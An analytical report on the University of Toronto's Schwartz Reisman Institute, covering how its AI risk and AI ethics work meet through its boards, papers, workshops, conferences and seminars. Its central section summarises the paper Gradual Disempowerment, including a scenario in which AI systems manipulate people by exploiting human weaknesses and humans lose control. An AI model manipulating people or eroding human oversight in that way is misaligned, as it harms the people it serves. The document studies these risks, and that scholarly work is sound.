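In 2026 the institute appointed a new Advisory Board and its first Scientific Advisory Committee to help carry out the plan. It describes their members as leaders in AI research, law, philosophy, public policy and industry. These descriptions don't show how the members divide between risk and ethics, because an AI researcher or a philosopher may work on either. The two earlier boards are easier to classify, and the table counts each member once, by main area of work.

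| Area | First board | 2024–26 board |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 3 (Bengio, Clark, Hinton) | 1 (Hinton) |
| Ethics of technology in use | 2 (Croak, Harris) | 1 (Croak) |
| Other AI research | 1 (Sutton) | 1 (Sutton) |
| Law | 1 (Prichard) | 1 (Prichard) |
| Politics and public policy | 2 (Schaake, Stein) | 2 (Schaake, Stein) |
| Business and philanthropy | 2 (Manyika, Roy) | 2 (Reisman, Roy) |

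The first column makes the risk side look stronger than it was, since Bengio and Hinton began their public warnings only after they had joined. On the ethics side, Marian Croak runs responsible AI at Google, and Tristan Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which criticises social media. Neither board had a scholar whose main subject was discrimination or labour. Members from industry appear in more than one of the table's groups. Four of the first board's 11 members worked for companies that develop AI (Clark, Croak, Hinton and Richard Sutton), as did two of the second board's eight (Croak and Sutton). Hinton is now also the institute's strategic adviser.

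### Losing control without a takeover

Duvenaud's most important work for the institute's two halves is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in one role after another, even if no machine rebels. Duvenaud is one of six authors and the only one from Toronto.

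Kulveit and colleagues first explain why systems such as economies and states serve people. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Governments and businesses also need people to do the work, so they can't let people starve or stay ignorant for long. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for workers matters more than deliberate steering, and is easy to miss because nobody has ever lived without it. They extend the word "alignment" to these systems, calling an economy or a state aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want.

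A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and she can pay for it because somebody pays her for her own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones. Somebody using a calculator, for example, still has to know what to calculate. AI may take over that judgement as well, which would leave people without harder tasks to move on to.

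Companies will find automation difficult to resist. A company that insists on human supervision of every decision will be slower than its rivals. Training an expert takes years, whereas an AI system can be copied with only more computers. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and meet safety rules for their workers, but few such obligations apply to machines. Even the expectation of automation speeds it up. If students think software will soon do all translation, fewer will train as translators, and companies will have to buy the software.

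Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In an invented economy that produces $1,000 billion a year, workers earn $600 billion in wages. AI then triples output, and the share paid in wages falls to 30 per cent. Workers now earn $900 billion, 50 per cent more than before, but their share of output has halved. This is relative disempowerment, and most people might enjoy it. If the share falls to 5 per cent instead, workers earn $150 billion, a quarter of their original wages. Absolute disempowerment begins at this point, because people with no other income would have to outbid data centres for land and electricity.

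Cultural ideas have so far needed people to invent, repeat and believe them, which limits how badly a culture can treat its members and still last. Once AI systems produce much of what people read and watch, and serve as companions to many of them, an idea can spread because it holds people's attention or because other machines pass it on. In the worst case, the systems exploit human weaknesses to manipulate people.

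Governments depend on citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has much less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Political scientists have long suspected that oil revenue makes governments less accountable for a similar reason. Soldiers' refusal to fire on crowds has ended more than one dictatorship, but an automated force would obey whoever controlled it. The state might become very efficient and still give voters no real role.

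People can normally use one of these systems to repair another, for instance by voting for higher taxes on companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all three at once, so that people can no longer do this. Suppose voters ask for a tax on AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs. The companies already supply most of the government's revenue, and they threaten to leave. They also pay for a campaign against the tax, and voters learn about the tax from news summaries and chatbots that the same companies run. The tax fails, the companies grow, and the next proposal has even less chance, even though nobody intended to disempower anyone.

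The final step, from lost influence to extinction, is less secure. Kulveit and colleagues reason that human life needs a lot of land, energy and other resources, and that people without power could not hold on to them. But a very rich economy could keep eight billion people alive with a small part of its output, if anything in it still had a reason to. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on extinction, because they count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if everybody lives comfortably. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

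### Objections and replies

Duvenaud argues that AI may not solve the problem even if it is well aligned and does what people want. When Rob Wiblin suggested that it would, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, Duvenaud answered that AI can be faithful to particular people or groups while civilisation as a whole still drifts towards outcomes nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake. A manager's perfectly obedient AI will replace the staff if asked, and the manager will ask if competitors have already replaced theirs.

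This reply holds if AI only obeys, but it is weaker if AI also gives good advice, because such systems could warn all the competing managers and negotiate a common limit among them far faster than lawyers could. The disagreement is about whether AI will improve bargaining between rivals more than it intensifies their rivalry. The paper gives reasons to expect more intense rivalry but no way to measure either effect.

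Another possible safeguard is for people who lose their wages to live on shares or a basic income, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep them prosperous. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Duvenaud discussed how property rights could erode. Shares are worth something only while courts and police enforce ownership, and the courts and police belong to a state that is ceasing to depend on its citizens. A basic income of $10 a day for eight billion people would cost about $29 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of what the world now produces. A much larger economy could easily afford it, but the recipients would still depend on the goodwill of whoever paid.

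The most detailed criticism comes from sociology. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the paper by Kulveit and colleagues depicts technology as driving events while society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, the paper includes feedback that speeds up the slide but omits feedback that would slow it. He argues that people interpret a new technology, form movements for and against it, and sometimes reverse its course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

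Jedlička slightly overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues do consider people using the state and culture to protect their economic power, and they explain why they expect this to fail. But their explanation is short, and they treat resistance mainly as something companies overcome. A labour historian would want to know which strikes and laws succeeded against earlier machines, and why.

Much of this dispute depends on timing, because a strike works if the employer needs the strikers. Resistance is therefore strongest before automation and weakest afterwards. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sharp break in society that could come before very powerful AI exists, caused by the expectation of it, much as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. People could change the outcome if they act on that expectation while employers and governments still need them, but the argument in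 *Gradual Disempowerment* becomes much harder to rebut if they wait until the losses are obvious. Early conflict could also go badly, for example by bringing to power a government that wants AI for surveillance.

### Labour and power as questions of survival

Ethics researchers who study work routinely examine strikes, unions, bargaining power and taxes on labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes these subjects part of an argument about human survival. A union that wins a say over automation would protect its members' jobs and, if the argument is right, a small part of humanity's influence over its future. This connects the two kinds of research better than a general statement that present and future harms are related, because it identifies a mechanism that researchers in both can study.

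The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also connects AI ethics with catastrophic risk, starting from ethics. According to Jedlička, her 2025 scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations. Each is much less severe than extinction, but together they wear down society's ability to recover until society collapses. Most of these harms are also topics in AI ethics.

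Kulveit and colleagues leave out some questions that ethics researchers would ask. They say they are not judging whether present institutions are ethical or just, and they write mostly about "humans" as a single group losing influence to machines. A farm worker on a coffee plantation has little influence over the economy now, and she would probably lose it long before the owner of an AI company does. The order matters for policy as well as for justice, because the people who lose influence first could warn everyone else, if somebody listens to them.

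Simplified versions of the scenario leave out even more. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns it into a flowchart in which widespread AI displaces workers who then cannot afford to live. It concludes that most of the remedy must come after the technology is developed, by managing its spread and meeting people's needs. A basic income would break that chain of events, but it would not address relative disempowerment or a state that no longer needs its citizens.

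The institute already has people who could fill these gaps. Its faculty affiliates include Rafael Grohmann, who studies worker-led governance of AI, and the political scientists Lynette Ong and Seva Gunitsky, who study repression and AI in autocracies. None of them co-wrote the paper. It combines risk and ethics, but its authors come from AI research and risk organisations, so it falls short of joint scholarship.

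### The post-AGI workshops

Duvenaud has pursued these questions in a series of workshops on what happens after AGI. For these discussions, participants assume that people can control AGI, so they set aside the takeover that worries Hinton and ask what a stable and tolerable society would look like afterwards. The institute supported the first workshop, Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria, which took place in Vancouver on 14 July 2025 alongside the ICML conference.

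The speakers for the 13 talks listed in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* came from AI safety, political science, law, economics and several policy organisations. Joe Carlsmith asked whether cooperative societies could survive against competitors that only want to multiply and consume resources. Richard Ngo suggested parents and children as a model of decent relations between very unequal beings. Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University presented evidence of a feedback loop in which people's writing comes to resemble AI output, entrenching particular values. Kirthana Singh Khurana, from the law faculty at the University of British Columbia, compared AI systems with corporations, which also need outside limits to make them serve the public.

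Two speakers examined the part of Duvenaud's argument about the state. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe on how technological competition can push states to cut protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell of GovAI replied with a model from evolutionary game theory, which studies which strategies survive repeated competition. In his model, two competing states can settle into a stable pattern that preserves welfare, according to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*. This result is much less encouraging if a dozen states can build advanced AI than if only the United States and China are serious competitors.

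Ten of the 13 recorded talks last between five and eight minutes, too short to settle much. Duvenaud said afterwards that he wished he had pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. He thought nobody had yet proposed a plausible course of events in which AGI arrives and human interests still count. He worried that the workshop might instead give the impression that experts were calmly dealing with the problem.

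The second workshop met in San Diego on 3 December 2025, during the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* listed Anton Korinek on the economics of AI that transforms society, Alex Tamkin of Anthropic on whether AI replaces workers or assists them, and Beren Millidge on when competition produces values that people would recognise. The institute's list of planned speakers also included Kasirzadeh; Iason Gabriel, who works on the ethics of AI at Google DeepMind; and William Cunningham, a psychologist at DeepMind and Toronto. This line-up came closer to a mix of risk and ethics than Vancouver's.

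The organisers planned a longer third workshop for 23 and 24 May 2026 at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists three themes: how politics could work when the economy no longer needs people, what roles AI systems might take in society, and where values would come from if people were not the only source of ideas. Announced speakers included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a reasonably good future, Michael Muthukrishna on cultural evolution, and David Krueger, one of Duvenaud's co-authors, on how to pause AGI. Seb Krier was to speak on bargaining at scale, a topic close to the unresolved question about AI advisers and rival companies.

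Economists and political scientists had a large part in these interdisciplinary events, and several talks concerned work, wealth or authoritarian rule. But none of the 13 talks in Vancouver was mainly about discrimination or how workers organise, and MacInnes was the only speaker there from Toronto. The series has produced recordings, transcripts and summaries, and Duvenaud began posting the San Diego talks online after the event. A paper by, say, Korinek and a scholar of labour rights would be a more lasting result.

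### Ties to AI companies

Everyone who has held a Schwartz Reisman chair has worked with a company that builds leading AI models. Hadfield advised OpenAI while she directed the institute, and Duvenaud and Grosse were working with Anthropic when the university appointed them. Jedlička writes that a few large technology companies and their financial and government partners control leading AI research in general.

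A company can influence a professor without giving orders. Researchers who want to study a company's unreleased model have to choose questions for which the company will let them use it. They may also hesitate to offend colleagues or to recommend a law that would hurt their employer. These are reasons for caution, but they don't show that anyone at the institute changed a result.

The choice of research subjects is a bigger concern for an institute that hosts both risk and ethics. Anthropic employs many people to work on misaligned models and has less reason to employ somebody who investigates, say, the working conditions of people who label its data. A professor of catastrophic risk can therefore get company salaries, computing power and models that a professor of labour would struggle to get. Risk research would grow faster than ethics research even if every paper in both fields were honest.

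The main argument for such ties is that they give researchers access to models and training data, which companies rarely share with outsiders. Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, for example, requires both. At Anthropic, Duvenaud worked on tests for catastrophic misalignment in future models, and Grosse helped to develop a safety tool. People who have worked inside a company also know which safety measures its engineers could realistically adopt. Grosse argues that universities complement work inside companies because they can ask more fundamental questions that are of no immediate use to a single company but may help many organisations.

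*Gradual Disempowerment* is some evidence that the ties haven't made Duvenaud timid. It concludes that aligning individual AI systems, which is the aim of much of the safety work at Anthropic and its rivals, is not enough. An ethics researcher might answer that the paper is still easy on the companies, because it attributes the harm to competition and not to any particular executive. Both readings are fair, since the paper criticises the industry's incentives much more than its decisions.

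Others at the institute have addressed AI companies' decisions about releasing models. After Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public as too dangerous, Lie and the security expert Bruce Schneier, a visiting fellow, wrote an article on who should make such choices, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Happening*. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher and faculty affiliate, wants universities to examine powerful models for cybersecurity threats before companies release them, according to the same source. His proposal would give academics some of the access that Duvenaud and Grosse got through Anthropic, without having to join the company. Companies would have to agree to it or a government would have to require it, and the examiners would need the right to publish their findings.

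## The annual conference, public panels and seminars

In Toronto, the institute runs an annual conference called Absolutely Interdisciplinary, a weekly seminar series, and occasional panels and lectures, such as Hinton's in 2023. These events are where the university's risk researchers and ethics researchers are most likely to hear each other speak, if they do at all. Duvenaud's post-AGI workshops have met in other cities.

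### One question for two disciplines

The first conference took place online from 4 to 6 November 2021. Hadfield thought that technologists and scholars in other fields often approach related problems from different angles, so each of the four main sessions put one question to two people from different disciplines. The institute asked its research leads to moderate and then lead a group discussion, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary conference sets out to explore new connections* (2021).

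Every pair included a technical AI researcher. Jeff Clune, who evolves neural networks, and Deborah Gordon, a biologist who studies ant colonies, discussed whether evolution could show how to build more powerful AI. Joel Leibo of DeepMind and the anthropologist Sarah Mathew discussed the minimum a system needs for human-like norms to emerge. Mathew had studied the Turkana, herders in Kenya who cooperate without a central government. In other pairs, a computer scientist and a legal and technology scholar discussed fairness, and another computer scientist and a philosopher discussed whether AI creates new ethical problems.

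Some speakers used each other's work. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New ideas and connections as Absolutely Interdisciplinary takes off* (2021) reports that Gordon connected her observations of ants with Clune's principle of modularity, which means building a system from partly independent parts. The conference drew more than 270 participants, close to the 300 registrants a year that the gift agreement required.

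The table gives a slightly generous count of the sessions that followed the original design each year. The count includes keynotes, panels and a closing lecture in 2024, but excludes the graduate workshops and a 2021 performance in which actors read out a language model's imitation of Shakespeare.

| Year | Sessions | Sessions pairing a technical researcher with someone from another field |
|---|---|---|
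| 2021 | 6 | 4 |
| 2022 | 6 | 4 |
| 2023 | 7 | 3 |
| 2024 | 7 | 2 |
| 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| 2026 | 5 | 2 |

The conference kept this design in its second year. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2022* (2022), one pair discussed whether people affected by an AI system's decision need an explanation or a justification. For example, the explanation for a program's refusal of bail might be that the accused lives in a certain postcode. That explanation could be accurate without giving a reason that a court should accept.

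After that the institute mixed in other formats. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2023* (2023), Richard Sutton takes part in two discussions. One fits the design, pairing him with the philosopher Julia Haas on whether all human goals amount to maximising a reward. The other pairs him with another technologist, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, on whether AI should stay aligned with human values for ever. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2024* (2024), Hadfield and the philosopher Peter Railton ask whether moral competence differs from normative competence. The two would differ in the town with the discriminating landlords, where a machine could follow the local norm perfectly and still act wrongly.

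Grosse gave his 2024 talk alone. It was on safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a given AI system does not pose a catastrophic risk. His was the first session at the conference whose abstract mentioned catastrophic risk. He gave it two months before he took up his chair.

The sessions at the Schwartz Reisman Institute's 2026 conference no longer all paired researchers from different disciplines, although the ticket page, *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2026* (2026), still said they would. New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill gave the keynote alone, and one session had three speakers. Another put two researchers on empathy and persuasion together with a psychologist as moderator and Hill as respondent. The session closest to the old format paired AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo with philosopher Raphaël Millière to discuss how to measure the cognitive capacities of AI.

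### Sorting the sessions by subject

A pair can span two disciplines without covering both risk and ethics, so the next table sorts the sessions of three conferences by the subject of their abstracts. A session counts as risk if its abstract concerns extinction, loss of human control, or dangers particular to the most capable systems, and as ethics if its abstract concerns bias, privacy, labour, accountability, manipulation or another harm of AI in use. It counts as both if a subject from each group is central to it, and as neither if no such danger or harm is its main subject.

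| Year | Risk | Ethics | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0 | 2 (fairness in machine learning; computational ethics) | 0 | 4 (Hadfield's opening talk; evolution and AI; cooperative intelligence; a panel on a new foundation and a new journal) |
| 2025 | 2 (governing frontier AI; limits on computing power) | 1 (accountability of AI agents) | 1 (gradual disempowerment) | 0 |
| 2026 | 0 | 4 (the keynote on relationships with AI; AI as a social agent; trust in AI; misinformation) | 0 | 1 (measuring cognitive capacities) |
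| Total | 2 | 7 | 1 | 5 |

The only session in the "both" column was Duvenaud's keynote on gradual disempowerment. It belongs there because job loss and weakened voting are central to his argument, but a strict reader would move it to risk, since he treats them as routes to an existential catastrophe. The 2026 session on measurement could also move to risk, because the last question in its abstract concerns safety and alignment. Neither change would add a session to the "both" column.

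Classifying sessions by subject can hide who took part. The 2021 panel on new initiatives counts as neither alignment nor ethics, because it covered funding and publishing for research on cooperation. But according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the panel included Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk and Ruairí Donnelly, a funder interested in the long-term effects of AI. Researchers concerned with the far future therefore had a place at the conference from the start, even though nobody gave a session on extinction. The institute did not sharply separate alignment from ethics in 2021, when it called alignment one of the key challenges in AI ethics.

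The two new chairs had been in post for less than a year when the 2025 conference took place, and its programme leaned towards risk. The institute advertised it as a conference on AI governance, risk and safety. It advertised the 2026 conference in almost the same words, but the sessions in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2026* (2026) were mostly about companionship, trust and public debate. The chairs' appointments evidently did not make safety the conference's permanent focus, nor did they produce a steady mixture of subjects, since the emphasis seems to shift with each year's theme.

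Sara Hooker's 2025 keynote was a missed opportunity for the two sides. Some governments apply stricter rules to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Hooker, who then led Cohere's research laboratory, argued that the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary* (2025). Ethics researchers object to these thresholds for a different reason, which is that they miss small programs that cause harm. Grosse moderated, and a second speaker could have asked whether any single threshold can serve both purposes.

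### Frontier rules and fair algorithms

The 2025 session on governing frontier AI came closest to having both kinds of researcher address the same question. The speakers included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and AI researcher who works on ethics, governance and safety. She sits on the steering committee of FAccT, the conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Nitarshan Rajkumar, another speaker, co-founded the UK's AI Security Institute and was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The moderator, Karina Vold, also works on both risk and ethics, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. The institute asked the speakers to weigh strategies for balancing innovation against risk.

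The two speakers had something worth arguing about. If Kasirzadeh is right that lesser harms can add up to a collapse, rules that screen each model for one sudden disaster will miss part of the danger. Somebody drafting such rules could fairly reply that regulators need a test they can apply to one company's model, and that nobody knows how to divide the blame for damage done by a hundred products together. The programme records whom the institute invited and what it asked them to discuss, but not whether they got as far as these arguments. Sharing a stage for 90 minutes also involves much less collaboration than writing a paper together.

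The 2021 session on fairness in machine learning was just as interdisciplinary, but both speakers came from the ethics side. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had co-founded a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency. Deirdre Mulligan, of Berkeley's School of Information, studied legal and technical ways to protect privacy and free expression. Engineers need a formal definition of fairness before they can audit a program, and the session was about how such definitions could include the broader notions found in law and philosophy.

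The programme in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2021* (2021) also includes the question of when the solution to unfairness is social and not technological. Take a hypothetical benefits program that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of eligible applicants in each of two neighbourhoods. It passes a test of equal error rates. But if the rejected applicants can't find out why they lost their money or appeal to a person, a lawyer will still call the program unfair, and adjusting the error rates won't fix that. The same question applies to machines that might escape control, but neither speaker was there to discuss it.

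Graduate fellows raised the sharpest joint question for AI safety and AI ethics at their 2024 workshop. Their session "Harming virtuously" began from the observation that both fields tend to assume that machines should do no harm, although armies already use AI weapons. A drone that reliably kills the person its operator selects does what the operator wants but not what the people it affects would want. Whether it is aligned therefore depends on whose wishes count, a question neither field can avoid. The fellows named both fields in the session's abstract, but they invited Branka Marijan, Leah West and Nisarg Shah, none of whom works mainly on catastrophic risk.

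### The panel at the October hackathon

The institute and the university's Data Sciences Institute sponsored a two-day hackathon and symposium on responsible collaboration between people and language models. It almost certainly took place in October 2024, after Grosse had received his chair. It included a panel on AI safety and ethics, moderated by Vold, with Grosse, Sheila McIlraith and Sedef Kocak, who directs professional development in AI at the Vector Institute.

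Each panellist approached safety differently. McIlraith distinguished AI safety from the engineering of safety-critical systems such as nuclear power plants, and said she had "a higher bar". She wanted AI to promote human flourishing and let people live with dignity and purpose. A system that put half a city out of work without injuring anyone would fail that standard. Grosse spoke about systems with potentially catastrophic abilities and said that developers who merely ask for trust give policymakers a poor foundation. Kocak emphasised the benefits for industry.

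They came closest to an exchange when Vold asked about AI in popular culture. Kocak thought media stories were useful because they show people's fears as well as the technology's promise. Responding to the common belief that worries about AI come from science fiction, Grosse said the early reasoning was rooted in philosophy, because researchers had no advanced systems to examine and had to rely on thought experiments. One could imagine, for example, an AI with a specific role whose every action serves that role.

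Grosse's history is fair, but a critic might use it against him, because a thought experiment can show that a disaster is possible without showing that it is likely. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI experts tackle questions about AI safety, ethics during panel discussion* reports no such challenge, and no disagreement or direct replies among the panellists about existential risk. The panel discussed both bias in training data and catastrophic abilities, but no panellist was known mainly for research on discrimination, labour or rights. The person with the best claim to both kinds of work attended as the questioner.

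### Seminars before and after the 2024 appointments

The institute has run its seminars since 2020. A speaker presents for 45 minutes and the audience discusses the talk for the rest of the session, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Seminar Series returns for fall 2022* (2022). Most sessions are online, and anyone can attend for free. This format is better for spreading ideas than for testing them, because an ethics researcher can object to a risk researcher's talk only if they happen to attend and get a turn to speak.

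The table compares the 11 speakers announced in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Upcoming SRI Seminars explore the societal implications of AI systems* (2023) with the nine speakers of winter 2026. The institute's event archive lists eight of the nine, and a University of Toronto events listing (2026) includes the ninth, Brad Knox, who studies AI companions.

| Speaker's field | Winter 2023 | Winter 2026 |
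|---|---|---|
| Computer science, AI and computer security | 4 | 6 |
| Law | 2 | 0 |
| Economics and management | 2 | 0 |
| Politics and public participation | 1 | 1 |
| Psychology, philosophy and linguistics | 2 | 1 |
| Medicine | 0 | 1 |

Computer scientists rose from about a third of the speakers to two thirds, but talks on catastrophic risk don't account for the increase. The earlier season had two safety researchers, Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. In the later season, only Zhijing Jin spoke mainly about AI safety, on the risks that emerge when several language models interact. The other computer scientists covered subjects such as misinformation, the integrity of digital systems and legal personhood for AI. Kate Larson's talk came closest to connecting AI safety with these other subjects, because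 she asked who decides what AI values and how to choose fairly when people disagree.

Two seasons are a small sample, and fall 2025, just before the second of them, would give a different impression. Three of the ten speakers listed in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Seminar Series continues in fall 2025 with leading voices* (2025) were law professors. Duvenaud spoke that October on tests for dangerous abilities. A week later, the legal scholar Peter Salib asked whether giving AI systems rights, including the rights to own property and make contracts, could reduce the danger of a catastrophic conflict with people. Two weeks after that, Lucy Suchman criticised the military thinking behind much of AI. Salib and Suchman would have made a lively pair under the conference's old design, but they spoke on separate Wednesdays.

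### Karen Hao on the empires of AI

The institute also invites critics of the companies its professors work with. On 11 March 2026 it hosted Karen Hao, a journalist whose book *Empire of AI* examines OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. She gave a 45-minute lecture, followed by 45 minutes of questions with Nathalie Smuha, a Toronto law professor who studies AI's effects on human rights and democracy, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Empire of AI* (2026).

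Hao compared AI companies to the British and Dutch empires, which grew rich on slavery and indentured labour. She told the story of Alex Kairu, who worked in Nairobi for Sama, a contractor that OpenAI hired to sort violent material for training its models. Sama paid him between $1.50 and $3.75 an hour for work that exposed him to descriptions of child abuse and suicide. Hao also said that AI companies, like empires, control the production of knowledge, according to *Deprogramming ourselves from the cult of OpenAI* (2026), an opinion piece in The Varsity.

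The comparison helps show who bears the burdens of a model and who gets the profits. It is weaker on coercion, because a worker in Nairobi can legally quit and an enslaved person could not. Hao could answer that the right to quit means little where there is no better job.

Smuha began the questions by saying that everybody uses tools such as ChatGPT. Hao objected that she doesn't, and asked who else in the hall avoided them. Quite a few people raised their hands. Hao thinks the first step in resisting the companies is to refuse to take the tools for granted, and the next is to build independent, open-source AI that would break OpenAI and Anthropic's hold on the industry.

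This last proposal contradicts Hinton's call for a ban on releasing large models for download. Hao thinks open models take power away from a few firms, while Hinton fears that they give it to criminals. They disagree less if Hao means small models for particular tasks, and the institute's summary does mention her interest in AI that uses fewer resources. Duvenaud or Grosse could have pressed her on this, and she could have asked them about Anthropic. But the institute chose a moderator from Hao's side of the field, so the event presented ethics research to a large audience without a debate between ethics and risk researchers.

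### After the meetings

At the end of the first conference, Hadfield said she wanted the institute to provide the "infrastructure of connecting people". The best evidence that it has done so would be a paper or grant whose authors say they met at one of its events. The institute's account of the conference mentions none, but it was published too soon afterwards for anyone to have finished one.

Leibo was already working with Hadfield, the institute's director, when they shared the conference's virtual stage in November 2021. The paper on the berry experiment, which they wrote with others, came out early in 2022, so the work must have begun before the conference. Leibo spoke at the conference again in 2023 and at the seminar in 2026. The 2026 session on trust also grew out of existing work, by a year-long working group on the subject.

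Vold now leads a grant-funded, three-year project worth US$3.6 million on whether AI can support human flourishing, together with Ashton Anderson, who had moderated Grosse's talk on safety cases, and Louis Tay of Purdue University. The panel Vold moderated may have influenced the project, since McIlraith named flourishing as her standard there. But the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary of the project doesn't mention the panel, and colleagues at one institute have many other chances to talk.

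Julián Posada's work appears to have the longest connection with the events. At the 2021 graduate workshop, he spoke about the outsourced workers who produce data for machine learning. The institute scheduled an event for 2 December 2026 on his *Platform Extractivism*, in which he argues that the platforms employing such workers continue colonial patterns of extraction. The workshop may have helped him develop the argument, but he was already studying data work when he spoke there, and the subject has remained within AI ethics.

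## Discussion groups, working groups and ethics teaching

The institute's discussion and working groups meet every few weeks. The institute also helps teach ethics to computer science students and pays fellows to study technology and society. If both risk researchers and ethics researchers take part, these activities give them more time together than a conference, where they may share a 90-minute panel and not see each other again for a year.

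### Five standing groups

The Schwartz Reisman Institute has three discussion groups, which people can join informally, and two working groups, each with a convenor and a planned end.

| Group | Host or convenor | Meetings | Participants | Subjects | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto AI Safety Discussion Group | The institute, the Vector Institute and the computer science department | Roughly monthly since 2021 | Anyone interested | Interpretability, rewards and side effects, robustness, unlearning, human oversight, governance | Discussion of recent papers |
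| Privacy Discussion Group | The institute | Monthly | Students, faculty and practitioners from computing, law, policy and social science | AI companions, deepfakes, neurotechnology, mass surveillance, children's privacy | Feedback on work in progress |
| Critical NLP Discussion Group | The institute | Every two weeks | Members of the university | Assumptions behind language technology | Discussion of papers that participants bring |
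| AI & Trust Working Group | Beth Coleman | Monthly, September 2025 to May 2026 | 65 members from universities, industry, government and civil society | Trust in AI and in the institutions that use it | A workshop; planned case studies, joint papers and a public report |
| Rights & AI Network | Anna Su | Monthly through winter 2027 | Members from law, social science, civil society and government | Human rights when machines make decisions | A workshop planned for summer 2027 |

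The AI safety group discusses how to specify a reward and how to prevent side effects. Both problems arise in Hadfield's example of the box-carrying robot and the vase. The group also covers AI governance, but not bias, labour or rights. The privacy group has a wider mix of disciplines, and its subjects belong to AI ethics.

Machine unlearning would suit a joint meeting of the two groups. It removes the influence of particular training data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. A patient who withdraws her consent may want her scans' influence removed from a hospital's model, and a safety researcher may want to remove a model's knowledge of how to grow a dangerous virus. Both need to know whether the information is gone or is still in the model but no longer appears in its output.

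The NLP in the Critical NLP group's name stands for natural language processing, the field that produced language models. The group assigns no reading. Participants bring a paper and ask what claim in it they would defend, what practice is taken for granted, or what idea from another field would change it. They could easily do this with a paper on alignment, for example by questioning the assumption that the ratings used to train a model, collected from a few hundred hired workers, represent everybody's wishes.

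Su, a law professor, divides her network's work into basic concepts of rights, digital constitutionalism, new claims such as legal personhood for AI, and the material conditions in which companies produce AI. Risk researchers also discuss personhood, as in Peter Salib's seminar on AI rights and conflict. The network has barely begun, since the Schwartz Reisman Institute accepted expressions of interest until 17 September 2026.

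The trust group is the easiest to check for overlaps because it publishes its list of members. The list includes Bruce Schneier, as well as Joshua Brecka and Cristina Getson, who both held institute fellowships in 2024, but not Duvenaud, Grosse, McIlraith or Vold. Only ten of the 65 members list a University of Toronto affiliation. The group therefore connects Coleman with people elsewhere more than it brings together the two kinds of researcher in Toronto.

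### The trust group and its white paper

Coleman studies data, cities and digital media. She divided the group into clusters on governance (21 members), law and rights (21), and communities and well-being (23). Members include a professor of religion, an engineer at Meta, a lawyer at Cohere and the director of AI ethics at Scotiabank. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, the only member with "safety" in her job title, gave one of the four keynotes at the group's workshop on 25 March 2026.

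The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI & Trust Working Group* lists "alignment, authority, and control" among the group's themes, which would have given risk researchers a reason to join. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR, a national research organisation, paid part of the group's costs and also funds McIlraith's work on safety measures for AI agents.

The institute's 2026 white paper came from an earlier, much smaller group, also led by Coleman. Its ten members came from computer science, engineering, psychology, criminology, information studies, health policy, public policy, literature, and the history and philosophy of science. They hoped to publish by the end of summer 2024, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI working group investigating the concept of trust from across disciplinary perspectives*. The institute previewed the paper at a round table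 in Paris in February 2025, according to *Building Trust in AI*, from the university's Knowledge Media Design Institute (KMDI), which Coleman directs. Coleman, the policy researcher Alicia Demanuele and the health policy scholar Joseph Donia belong to both trust groups.

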